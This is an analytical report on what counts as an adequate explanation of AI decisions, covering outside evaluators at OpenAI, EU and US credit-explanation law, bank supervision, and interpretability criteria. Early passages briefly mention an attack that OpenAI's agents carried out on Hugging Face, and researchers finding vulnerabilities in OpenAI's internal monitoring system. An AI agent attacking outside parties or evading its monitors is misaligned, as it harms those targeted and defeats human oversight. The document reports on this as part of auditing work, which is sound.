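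Only Goodfire's assignment centres on analysing the models' internals. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. Such work may make the models safer, but outsiders will find it no easier to contest explanations that mostly stay with the developer.

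The other assignments concern training incentives, monitoring and tests of behaviour, and access produces results in those areas. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring system after three weeks of stress-testing. These arrangements let outsiders check whether a developer's safeguards work, but are much less help in checking a developer's explanation of how a model works.

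Critics say OpenAI has not kept its September promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with staff who are not on an approved list. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet.

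Even with wider access, outside auditors can face more material than they can analyze themselves. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts how three outside researchers investigated the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on the AI company Hugging Face in July. They had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Auditors who rely on such tools therefore also need a way to check them.

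Financial ties can also compromise an audit. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture, already a business partner, to work as an embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team. These arrangements are voluntary, unlike an audit required by law, so a developer that disliked the findings could decline to renew the arrangement.

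## What regulators and courts require an explanation to deliver

Lenders in Europe and the United States have less choice than AI developers about explaining their systems, because the law requires them to explain certain refusals of credit. Any such law sets at least part of a standard for an adequate explanation. A complete standard would specify the behaviour to be explained, the audience, the purpose, the test and the threshold for passing it. Nearly all of these laws name an audience, but few describe a test, and the threshold is usually an adjective such as "meaningful" or "sufficient".

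### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in court as CK, relying on an automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. CK demanded it, and in her case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union gave the fullest judicial account so far of what those words require.

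Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight, and claimed anything further was a trade secret. The Vienna court that referred the case to Luxembourg saw clear signs that the company's information was false. The score disclosed to CK showed very good credit standing, but the profile behind the refusal rated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

Austrian authorities could not agree on whether she had received enough. The data protection authority ordered the company to disclose more, and in 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that CK still could not understand how her score had come about. The City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce that decision, then ruled that the company had done its duty, although it had added nothing. CK challenged this ruling, and the Vienna court appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list:

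- the personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula for the score
- the value CK received for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted the company to list the scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. All this would have let CK recalculate her own score and compare it with others, which is a demanding standard of auditability.

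The Court of Justice instead held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to follow either. The complexity of a company's system does not excuse it from giving this explanation, which is mainly meant to let the person give her point of view and contest the decision.

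The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful, and "concise" limits its length. Suzuki and Wang's theorem shows that these requirements can conflict, but it implies almost nothing about a single yes-or-no decision. The judgment also requires only the procedure and principles, which is much less than listing every intermediate value in a network.

The Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation that tells CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. A loan applicant, for example, might be told "with a debt ratio of 38% instead of 45%, we would have approved you". Anyone with access to the network can check that statement by changing one number and running the network again. SHAP scores would not be a substitute, because they do not reliably indicate what happens when a feature changes.

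A lender may have several true statements of this kind to choose from. The network might also have approved the applicant if she had made one late payment instead of three, or if her accounts were ten years older, though she can't change their age. The judgment doesn't specify which statement she should receive. These statements also describe only the network's outputs, so a court that accepts one would have to interpret "principles" as what the system responds to rather than how it calculates.

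CK may never see the trade secrets herself. If a company claims that information is protected, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or court, which examines it and decides case by case how much she receives. Austrian law generally denied people access when this would reveal a business secret, but the Court ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

This gives some protection against false explanations, which had worried the Vienna court. It works less well against a company that claims no secrets and gives a plausible but false account. Under the GDPR, a supervisory authority can demand any information it needs for its tasks, but somebody first has to suspect that something is wrong. CK had reason to be suspicious because her good score didn't fit the refusal, but most applicants would have no such clue.

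### Two articles of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, contains a second right to an explanation. Article 86, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lets a person ask the deployer (the organisation using the system) for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing creditworthiness. It applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

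This right extends to decisions that a person makes based on a system's output, whereas CK's right under the GDPR covers only those made by a machine alone. The GDPR right can still apply when a person makes the final decision, because the Court of Justice had held in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR would still govern many credit refusals. An essay published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, argues for this reason that Article 86 may have limited practical effect.

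An explanation can also satisfy Article 86 with less information about the model. Suppose a loan officer refuses an applicant after seeing the network's risk score. The lender might tell the applicant that the network supplied a score, that the officer gave it great weight, and that her debt ratio was too high. On a literal reading, this covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision without explaining why the network produced that score. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation, insists that explanations enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), published on the website of Austria's social affairs ministry, similarly says that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. If judges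 adopt that purpose, the lender's short answer might not be enough.

The other relevant provision, Article 13, covers what a developer must tell deployers, the organisations that use its system. The European Commission's consolidated text requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The accompanying instructions must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. They must also describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, but they do not have to include a metric for the quality of that information.

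The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The amending regulation, in the version published by the Council of the European Union (2026), postpones Article 13 but not the chapter that contains Article 86. Article 13 will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in products such as medical devices. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general starting date is still 2 August 2026, so the right to an explanation in Article 86 appears to be in force already.

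A lender could dispute this because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists credit assessment and that this is enough. But for high-risk systems in use before the postponed rules start, the amended Act applies only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. If the Act is read literally, a private lender that installs a network in November 2027 and never significantly redesigns it could avoid Article 86 indefinitely, though the GDPR would still apply.

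### Principal reasons in American credit law

American lenders have had to explain credit refusals for decades. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a refused applicant to a statement of the specific principal reasons. The lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of the required score or its internal standards. The rule is meant to discourage discrimination and teach applicants why they were refused.

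The official commentary on the regulation comes closer to setting a test than either EU law. It requires faithfulness, because the stated reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered. It also requires a limited form of completeness, because a lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

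It also describes two acceptable ways to find the principal reasons. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average. One averages the points of applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other averages the points of all applicants. In the following invented example, the pass mark is 88 and the applicant has 65 points.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
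|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 20 | 35 | 15 | 30 | 10 |
| Late payments | 15 | 22 | 7 | 32 | 17 |
| Age of accounts | 30 | 33 | 3 | 38 | 8 |

The main reason for the lender's decision is the applicant's debt ratio under one explanation method and her late payments under the other. A lender that gives only the top reason could lawfully give her either one. If it gives both, she learns the same two facts whichever method it chose.

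These comparisons closely resemble feature attribution. For a scorecard that adds up points, each factor's SHAP score is the applicant's points for that factor minus the baseline group's average. The debt ratio would score −15 with one baseline and −10 with the other. The commentary had in effect allowed two baselines for an additive attribution long before SHAP existed.

The commentary allows other methods if their results are substantially similar, but it was plainly written for scorecards. A neural network has no separate points for each factor, because the effect of a late payment may depend on the debt ratio. The lender therefore has no scorecard result to compare other results with. It can calculate SHAP scores for the network, but the regulation sets no standard for their accuracy.

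In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that a lender can't excuse a missing or vague explanation by saying its algorithm is too complicated to understand. The Court of Justice later took the same position. The Bureau also warned lenders that after-the-fact explanations are approximations, which they must be able to validate. In a second circular, in 2023, it added that picking the closest reason from a sample form isn't enough if that reason doesn't reflect the actual one.

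Circulars are only guidance, and the Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025. But withdrawing the two circulars would not end a lender's duty to give specific and accurate reasons, because that duty comes from the Act and the regulation.

American and European applicants can therefore receive different explanations. Regulation B's commentary doesn't require a lender to say how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so "length of residence" can be enough. The lender also doesn't have to say what change would have led to approval. CK could receive that information if the Vienna court follows the EU Court of Justice's suggestion.

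### What bank supervisors expect

Bank supervisors are concerned instead that a poor model can lose money even if every customer receives a good explanation. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators, replaced guidance from 2011. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The new guidance mentions interpretability once, in its advice on checking whether a model's design is sound. Where examining the theory behind a model is impractical, the guidance suggests alternatives such as "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". A bank could therefore compare its neural network with a simpler model without explaining how the network works. This fits Krishnan's view that an explanation is only one means to an end.

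Auditability is more prominent in the guidance. Sound practice includes "effective challenge", in which objective reviewers criticise a model and get it changed if necessary. These reviewers need relevant expertise, independence and enough influence within the bank. A bank that buys a model should understand its design and performance, even if the bank doesn't receive the code, data or methodology. How much understanding is enough depends on the bank's size and the model's importance.

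The guidance creates no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they may still act on unsafe practices or violations of law. It also excludes generative AI, which produces content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because both are new and changing quickly. The guidance therefore covers a network that only scores loan applications, but not a language model that writes the officer's recommendation. Banks have to decide for themselves how to control the excluded systems.

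At the same time, the OCC, which supervises national banks and helped write the guidance, withdrew several older documents, including a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models that had an appendix on their compliance with the law. *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in the trade publication American Banker, complains that bankers must now sort out many of the problems of AI for themselves.

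British and Canadian supervisors take a broader approach, under which a poor explanation is a reason to check a model more carefully but doesn't automatically disqualify it. The Bank of England's SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, treats explainability as one factor that banks may consider when they rate a model's complexity, and more complex models get closer scrutiny. Canada's Guideline E-23, which takes effect in May 2027, explicitly covers AI and machine learning and asks for controls in proportion to a model's risk.

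The Financial Stability Institute advises supervisors worldwide. Its 2025 paper *Managing Explanations* notes that existing rules on model risk often require explainability only implicitly, through duties such as documentation and validation. The paper also warns that common explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME, can be inaccurate or unstable. It suggests that supervisors could accept a less explainable model if it performs better and the bank manages the added risk.

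For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, the paper suggests measures such as restricting complex AI to certain kinds of exposure or setting a floor for the model's result. Suppose a standard method requires €100 million of capital and the AI model calculates €60 million. With a floor of 72.5% of the standard figure, the bank would have to hold at least €72.5 million. The floor limits the damage from a model that nobody can explain adequately, and regulators can apply it without defining an adequate explanation.

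### Standards bodies and frontier developers

Technical standards might be expected to supply the missing tests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles of explainable AI in 2021:

1. The system gives evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
2. The intended recipients can understand the explanation.
3. The explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works.
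4. The system operates only under the conditions for which it was designed, or when it is sufficiently confident in its output.

The third principle is faithfulness, which NIST separates from the accuracy of the decision. A lender's network could make a correct decision and give a false explanation of it. The fourth principle concerns what the system does when it reaches the limits of its competence, which none of the rival standards discussed so far covers. NIST sets no minimum standard for meeting any of the principles, partly because different recipients need different explanations.

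ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international technical specification, describes approaches to making AI systems explainable and interpretable. It organises them by the objectives of the people who need the explanation, including developers and users. This can help an organisation choose a method, but it doesn't certify that the resulting explanation is good enough.

Laws on the most capable models mostly don't require developers to explain how those models work. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents. When they release a new model, they must also publish information about their assessments of catastrophic risk and the involvement of outside evaluators. They don't have to explain the model's internal mechanisms, so a developer could comply with an accurate report on what its model did in tests,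 even if nobody knew why. The voluntary White House pledge on outside auditors concerns who checks a developer, and the auditor would still need a standard for judging an explanation.

The table compares the main texts. "Model as a whole" means that a reviewer examines the model's general soundness rather than one decision.

| Text | Behaviour explained | Audience | Purpose | Test of the explanation | Threshold |
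|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as the Court of Justice reads it | How a system used one person's data | That person | To contest the decision | None fixed; the effect of changed data may be enough | Concise and intelligible |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of one decision | The person affected | Not stated in the article | None | "Clear and meaningful" |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The system's output | The deployer | To interpret and use the output properly | None | "Sufficiently transparent" |
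| US Regulation B | One refusal | The applicant | To discourage discrimination and inform the applicant | Two accepted ways to rank factors, or a similar one | Specific principal reasons, usually no more than four |
| US model-risk guidance | Model as a whole | The bank's reviewers | To manage model risk | Interpretability measures are optional | None |
| UK SS1/23 and Canada's E-23 | Model as a whole | The bank's reviewers and supervisors | To manage model risk | None fixed | In proportion to the model's risk |
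| NIST's four principles | An output or process | Whoever needs the explanation | Depends on the recipient | None fixed | None |
| California's SB 53 | No explanation of internal mechanisms required | – | – | – | – |

Only Regulation B's commentary gives lenders a step-by-step procedure, and that procedure was designed for scorecards rather than neural networks.

### Is the vagueness a defect?

Some of the vagueness is clearly deliberate. In CK's case, the Court of Justice noted that "logic involved" can cover a wide range of systems. It also compared the word "meaningful" across the GDPR's language versions: the Dutch and Portuguese stress usefulness, the Romanian relevance, and the Spanish and Polish importance. The Court treated these meanings as complementary rather than choosing one. It went further on trade secrets, prohibiting member states from fixing the result of the balancing exercise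 in advance.

A precise rule about the inside of a network could also be easy to exploit. Suppose a regulation required any circuit offered as an explanation to have a faithfulness score of at least 80%. Such scores depend heavily on how the circuit is tested, so a developer could pass by choosing a favourable test. To prevent this, the regulator would have to prescribe every detail of the test. Researchers still disagree about those details, and changing a regulation takes much longer than changing a benchmark.

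Regulation B's two detailed methods are clear and easy to check for a scorecard, but lenders now have to guess how to apply them to a neural network. The regulation's broader terms, "specific" and "principal", have remained more useful because they apply to both kinds of model.

But vague wording can mean a long wait for the person it protects. CK's dispute was over a contract for €10 a month, yet more than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in her favour in October 2019 and the judgment from Luxembourg. The case then had to return to Vienna, where the national court still had to decide exactly what Dun & Bradstreet must tell her. Few refused customers would pursue a claim for so long. The company also had little guidance on what to disclose, because the city council accepted the explanation that a court had already found inadequate.

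The argument for leaving the test open is weaker for single decisions than for claims about a network's internal mechanisms. If a lender tells an applicant that a debt ratio of 38% would have led to approval, one more run of the network shows whether that is true. A regulator could require every such statement to hold when the lender changes only the named data and keeps the rest of the file and the network the same. That test would be definite and wouldn't depend on any theory of how networks work. It would not ensure that the lender chose the most useful statement, but a court could still judge that from the circumstances.

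A standard applied case by case also needs cases to make it precise. Because CK persisted, companies now know that giving only a formula is not enough and that a complex model must still be explained, and they have one example of what a court might accept. The American bank guidance is much less likely to become more precise, because supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, and their examinations are largely confidential, so other banks seldom learn what an examiner found adequate.

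The American regulators have a reasonable defence for excluding generative AI. They say the technology is new and changing quickly, and a detailed rule based on poor knowledge could do harm. That is a reason to postpone choosing a technique or a number, but regulators could still state what an explanation of such a system is for and who should be able to check it. Their guidance already does something similar for other models through effective challenge.

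## Whether agreement can settle what is adequate

Regulators who wait for generative AI to mature before setting rules may be waiting for the wrong thing. Someone could argue that people already know enough and only need to agree on a standard:

1. For each purpose, somebody can write a criterion that others can check.
2. No theorem rules out meeting such a criterion to a useful degree.
3. Researchers, auditors and regulators have not adopted criteria of this kind.
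4. Agreement is therefore what is missing.

The argument works well for a single loan refusal, because running the network once more is enough to check the lender's claim that a debt ratio of 38% would have led to approval. Whether it also works for claims about what happens inside a network is less clear.

The claim about theorems is the easiest to accept, since the impossibility results concern exact explanations or worst cases. They don't rule out useful approximations, but that doesn't show that such approximations exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi identify an unproven conjecture on which mechanistic interpretability depends, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its weak form holds that people can understand most of the behaviour that matters, and its strong form that they can understand all of it. They offer no argument for either form and leave the exact definitions to later work. A network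 may use concepts that people don't have yet but could learn from a good explanation. It may also use what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which affect its output but can't be conveyed to a person by any explanation. Researchers could therefore agree that an explanation of a language model must let readers predict 90% of its refusals, and then find that no explanation people can understand does so.

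### Criteria for failures that nobody has foreseen

People can write checkable criteria for narrow claims. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) proposes one for the explanations that language models give of their own answers. Most tests of these explanations use only text and behaviour, for example by checking whether the explanation mentions something that affected the answer. In the paper's test, the experimenter controls a cause and measures whether it influences the model's internal computation while the model writes its explanation, whether or not the text names it. A model could pass a test of the text but fail this one if it named the right cause by guessing what usually leads to such answers.

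Broader criteria leave more to judgement. *From Approximation to Emergence* defines a mechanistic explanation as a description of internal variables and causal pathways that is localised, compositional, predictive on new examples and testable by interventions. The definition always applies relative to a particular behaviour and set of examples. It requires tests on new examples and interventions, but does not specify how localised a description must be.

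Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, offer a more formal version. They require that explaining a model's parts and combining the results give the same account of its behaviour as explaining the whole model. Finding a good explanation then becomes an optimisation problem with two measures, faithfulness and complexity. A researcher might look for the simplest explanation that is at least 95% faithful, but would still have to choose the 95% threshold.

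A criterion is hardest to write when the purpose is to find failures that nobody has thought of. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* gives an example of a clear, popular criterion that measured the wrong thing. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. Researchers measured accuracy on shared datasets until they discovered that accidental clues in the data often let models answer correctly after seeing only one of the sentences. They could write a better criterion only after this discovery. Srikanth and Rudinger later found that models trained on both sentences did not necessarily rely on the clues, so a rule that rejected every model trained on such data would also have been wrong.

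A defender of the institutional argument could set a criterion for the search instead of for its findings. For example, the criterion might require a developer to plant five flaws of different kinds in copies of its model, and an outside team to find at least four within six weeks. Anyone could check whether the team succeeded, but the result would measure the team's skill at finding the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to plant. The premise therefore holds for purposes that people can state precisely, but for a purpose like "find whatever is wrong" they can write only a substitute criterion.

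### What researchers share and what they have proposed

Shared benchmarks such as MIB and AxBench already give the researchers who use them a common test, though they set no passing score, so the claim that nobody has adopted checkable criteria is a little too strong. Researchers agree less on vocabulary. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), researchers in mechanistic interpretability share no formal definition of a "mechanistic description", and their field remains largely qualitative. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that "feature" can mean a single neuron, a direction in the space of activations or an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. It attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

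*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* proposes three common criteria for explanations and grades four families of methods. An explanation is falsifiable if some test could prove it wrong, reproducible if repeated runs and small changes lead to the same mechanism, and predictive if it lets researchers correctly forecast what will happen under new conditions.

| Family of methods | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
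|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models base their outputs on concepts that experts have labelled, such as visible signs of disease in an X-ray. Attention-based explanations identify the words that attention heads weight most heavily. None of the four families meets all three criteria, but the paper doesn't define a test or threshold for a "yes", so another group could grade them differently. The grades also apply to whole families, whereas people have to judge particular explanations. For example, a researcher who predicts that removing one probe's direction will cut a model's accuracy below 60% has made a falsifiable claim, whatever the grade for probing in general.

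Barez and colleagues make a more detailed proposal. Their framework has five dimensions, each with several possible measures.

| Dimension | Question | One of the proposed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the effects of interventions? | Correlation between scores and effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the named parts explain? | Share of inputs on which they have a meaningful effect |
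| Stability | Does the result survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement between runs with different random seeds |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Performance lost when researchers ablate them |
| Human interpretability | Can people understand and use the explanation? | Improvement in people's predictions |

For example, if a network's average logit difference on the name task is 3.5 and falls to 1.4 when researchers ablate the circuit, the circuit's necessity is 1 − 1.4/3.5 = 0.6.

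Specificity is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on all the behaviours tested. Ablating the circuit changes the target behaviour by 2.1. If it also changes two control behaviours by 0.7 each, specificity is 2.1/3.5 = 0.6. A researcher who tested only one of these controls would report 2.1/2.8 = 0.75 for the same circuit.

Completeness depends on a similar choice of how large an effect must be to count as meaningful. If ablation changes five inputs' scores by 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.2 and 2.0, the circuit covers 60% of the inputs if the minimum effect is 0.5 and 80% if it is 0.2. Two research groups could therefore agree on the formulas and still give the same circuit different scores.

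The proposed procedure gives researchers less room to make choices that favour their results. They first define the model, the behaviour and the criteria for success. They choose baselines, such as random directions or individual neurons, and run their method with different seeds and settings. They must then report the results on all five dimensions, including failures. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are not the only correct ones, and that the full procedure may require too many resources for large studies. They call the framework a starting point for standardisation.

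It also has no rule for judging an explanation that scores well on four dimensions and badly on the fifth. Auditability is not one of the dimensions, so a developer could report excellent scores for a network that nobody outside the company can examine.

### Agreeing before the right parts are known

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because people might agree on a bad standard. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw this warning from neuroscience. Early researchers found neurons that responded to faces or to bars at a particular angle, and suggested that such cells explained how the brain represents objects. Researchers later turned to information carried jointly by many neurons, and then to how the activity of whole populations changes over time. In the prefrontal cortex, they could still read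 out information about a task after excluding every neuron that responded selectively to it. Researchers following a rule that an explanation must name the responsible neurons would have missed this information.

Agreeing on a causal test could have misled people too. Suddenly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing immediately, but if the region is permanently destroyed, the birds recover their song after a while. Sudden silencing also disturbs the regions that receive signals from the silenced one, so it exaggerates what that region contributes. Researchers who had agreed to use silencing as their test of necessity would have reached a clear verdict but overestimated the region's importance.

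Hu and colleagues report similar problems in artificial networks. Separately trained sparse autoencoders may find different individual features, while the subspaces those features occupy (the sets of directions they cover together) stay much the same. Autoencoders might therefore fail a reproducibility test for single features but pass one for subspaces. Similarly, a circuit's algorithm may stay fairly constant during training and across model sizes while the components that carry it out change.

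Hu and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat the unit of explanation as a hypothesis. Someone who finds a selective neuron should check whether the wider population can do the same job without it, and someone who finds a pattern across a population should check whether a few neurons are enough. They want researchers to keep repeating these checks, because the results may show that the original unit was wrong.

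The parallel with the brain is limited because researchers can read and change every activation in a network, so they may correct their mistakes much faster than neuroscientists did. Hu and colleagues also propose common rules themselves, but these cover how to draw conclusions and leave the choice of unit open. Not knowing the right units is therefore a good reason not to require explanations in terms of neurons or autoencoder features, but a much weaker reason to delay rules about evidence. It also doesn't affect whether a debt ratio of 38% would have led to approval.

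### What context can decide

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that an explanation answers a question, and that context determines what the question means and which answers are relevant. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, applies this idea to machine learning. When a loan applicant asks why the lender refused her, she may want to know why it refused her rather than approving her, which small changes to her file would have led to approval, or why the lender used this network at all. A list of similar files that the network approved would answer the second question but not the third. Räz warns that focusing on what the applicant could change takes the network for granted, when the network may be what she ought to challenge.

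If van Fraassen is right, a single standard for every purpose would be a mistake, because people ask different questions. His view seems to help the institutional argument, since a community could agree on which questions matter and which answers to accept. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that without limits on what counts as relevant, anything could explain anything. Suppose a lender and an applicant agreed that the length of a surname is relevant to credit. "Your surname has seven letters" would then explain the refusal, even if the network never received her name and so could not have used it in the decision.

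People have accepted irrelevant explanations of networks. Some popular saliency maps looked convincing although they hardly depended on what the network had learned. Räz avoids this problem by having context determine which question to answer, but not which facts can answer it. If the question is which small changes would lead to approval, the answer has to draw on the network's decision boundary, which separates the files it approves from those it refuses.

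Räz gives the scientific community a role in judging whether people can grasp an explanation, because this shouldn't depend on one reader's ability. He adds that the community can disagree and can be wrong. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows how this can affect a test that compares AI agents' conclusions about circuits with explanations written by people. The agents appeared to do about as well as human researchers, but the apparent agreement hid problems with the evaluation. In general, a system could lose marks in such a comparison for correctly finding a part that the human researchers missed. The paper proposes a measure based on functional similarity, which doesn't need a human answer.

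People who share the same criteria can still disagree, as Thomas Kuhn argued in the 1970s. He listed accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness as marks of a good scientific theory. He thought scientists share these values but interpret and weigh them differently, so the list influences their choices without determining them. Suppose one circuit has 20 parts and a faithfulness score of 0.80, and another has 60 parts and a score of 0.95. Two researchers who accept both measurements and value both simplicity and faithfulness can still prefer different circuits.

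A committee could end that dispute by fixing how much weight each criterion gets. Kuhn thought that differences in weighting can be useful, because they spread a community's effort over several theories while nobody knows which one will succeed. This is a good reason not to impose one set of weights on research, but it matters less to a bank that has to approve or reject a model by a deadline.

### Explanatory virtues as a middle position

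Ayonrinde and Jaburi try to combine a standard that depends on the user with one that depends on the network. They accept that the best explanation depends on the user's goal, since a rough intervention needs less detail than a safety guarantee. It also depends on the user's concepts and assumptions. For example, someone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that the network represents features as directions and that few of them are active at once. So no single level or measure of precision is right for everyone who interprets a network.

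Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network's internal computation is a definite target for explanation, and that explanatory faithfulness measures how closely an explanation matches it. They count an explanation as mechanistic only if it describes the network itself and not the surrounding software, refers to things that really exist in the network, traces a continuous chain from cause to effect, and makes predictions that could turn out false.

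Many explanations could meet these conditions, so *Evaluating Explanations* lists virtues for choosing between them. It distinguishes virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, from properties that researchers happen to value. A community might prefer features with vivid labels, for instance, but vividness would be a virtue only if vivid labels were more often correct.

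Their list includes Kuhn's five criteria and adds others from several traditions in philosophy. One addition is co-explanation, which rewards an explanation for connecting observations:

co-explanation = log [P(all the data | E) / product of P(each observation | E)],

where *E* is the explanation. Suppose a network either passes or fails each of two tests, and it passes both. One explanation gives each pass a probability of 1/2 but holds that a single mechanism makes the two results always match. Another gives the same probabilities but treats the tests as independent. The first explanation gives the observed pair a probability of 1/2, so its co-explanation is log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit. The other gives the pair a probability of 1/4 and scores zero.

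Another virtue, which comes from the physicist David Deutsch, is being hard to vary. An explanation has this virtue if no small edit improves

log P(data | E) − k(E),

where *k* measures complexity. Take the rule "the network refuses above 40%", and suppose that it gives any contrary case a probability of 1/1,024. Adding an exception for one observed file would gain about 10 bits of accuracy. If describing the exception takes 20 bits, the edit makes the total worse and the original rule stands. But if an equally short exception, such as "unless the applicant works for the bank", accounts for three contrary files, it gains about 30 bits and improves the explanation. The measure therefore discourages people from rescuing a bad theory with one excuse after another. An auditor looking for hidden exceptions would still want to know about the single file, although the measure counts against including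 it.

Simplicity is harder to define. *Evaluating Explanations* offers three measures: the number of things the explanation mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that produces it. These measures can rank explanations differently. By the first measure, a circuit with five parts is simpler than one with ten. But if each of the five parts takes 100 words to describe and each of the ten takes only ten words, the five-part circuit's description is five times as long.

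Under the framework, an explanation must be falsifiable and give a causal mechanism, and simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary matter most in choosing between explanations. The framework doesn't assign weights to these criteria, so Kuhn's problem remains. It also only helps choose the better of two explanations, while a standard of adequacy has to determine whether an explanation is good enough. The better explanation may still be too poor for a safety decision, and an applicant who wants to correct her file may find the worse one sufficient.

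### How other fields fixed standards

Economists faced a similar problem with causal claims. Suppose a researcher says that a training course raises wages. Nobody can observe what the same person would earn both with and without the course. To estimate the effect, the researcher may assume that one person's participation doesn't change another's wage. She may also assume that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, whether someone took the course is unrelated to what she would have earned with or without it. The second assumption fails if more ambitious people enrolled and nobody recorded ambition. Once the researcher has stated that assumption, critics can look for unrecorded differences of this kind.

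*Position* bases its disclosure rule for interpretability on this practice. The economists' norm requires researchers to state the assumptions behind a causal claim. It doesn't settle whether particular assumptions are believable, or even which formal framework to use, since some researchers work with pairs of possible outcomes and others with causal graphs. *Position* doesn't measure whether the norm made economic findings more reliable, so the precedent mainly shows that people can share a rule for arguing without first agreeing on a theory.

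MIAME, the reporting standard for experiments on gene activity, specified only what researchers should disclose about their samples, data, experimental design and procedures. It didn't specify how to analyse the results or how strong the evidence had to be. A badly designed experiment could still meet the standard, but the disclosures would help other people notice the flaws.

GRADE, a system that medical reviewers began developing in 2000, comes closer to a standard of adequacy. Reviewers use it to rate the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for problems such as bias, imprecise results or conflict between studies, and can raise it for reasons such as a very large effect. A panel that recommends a treatment also considers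 harms, costs and what patients value. Reviewers who use GRADE agree on the scale and on the reasons they must consider, but they still have to judge how serious each problem is, so two panels can rate the same evidence differently.

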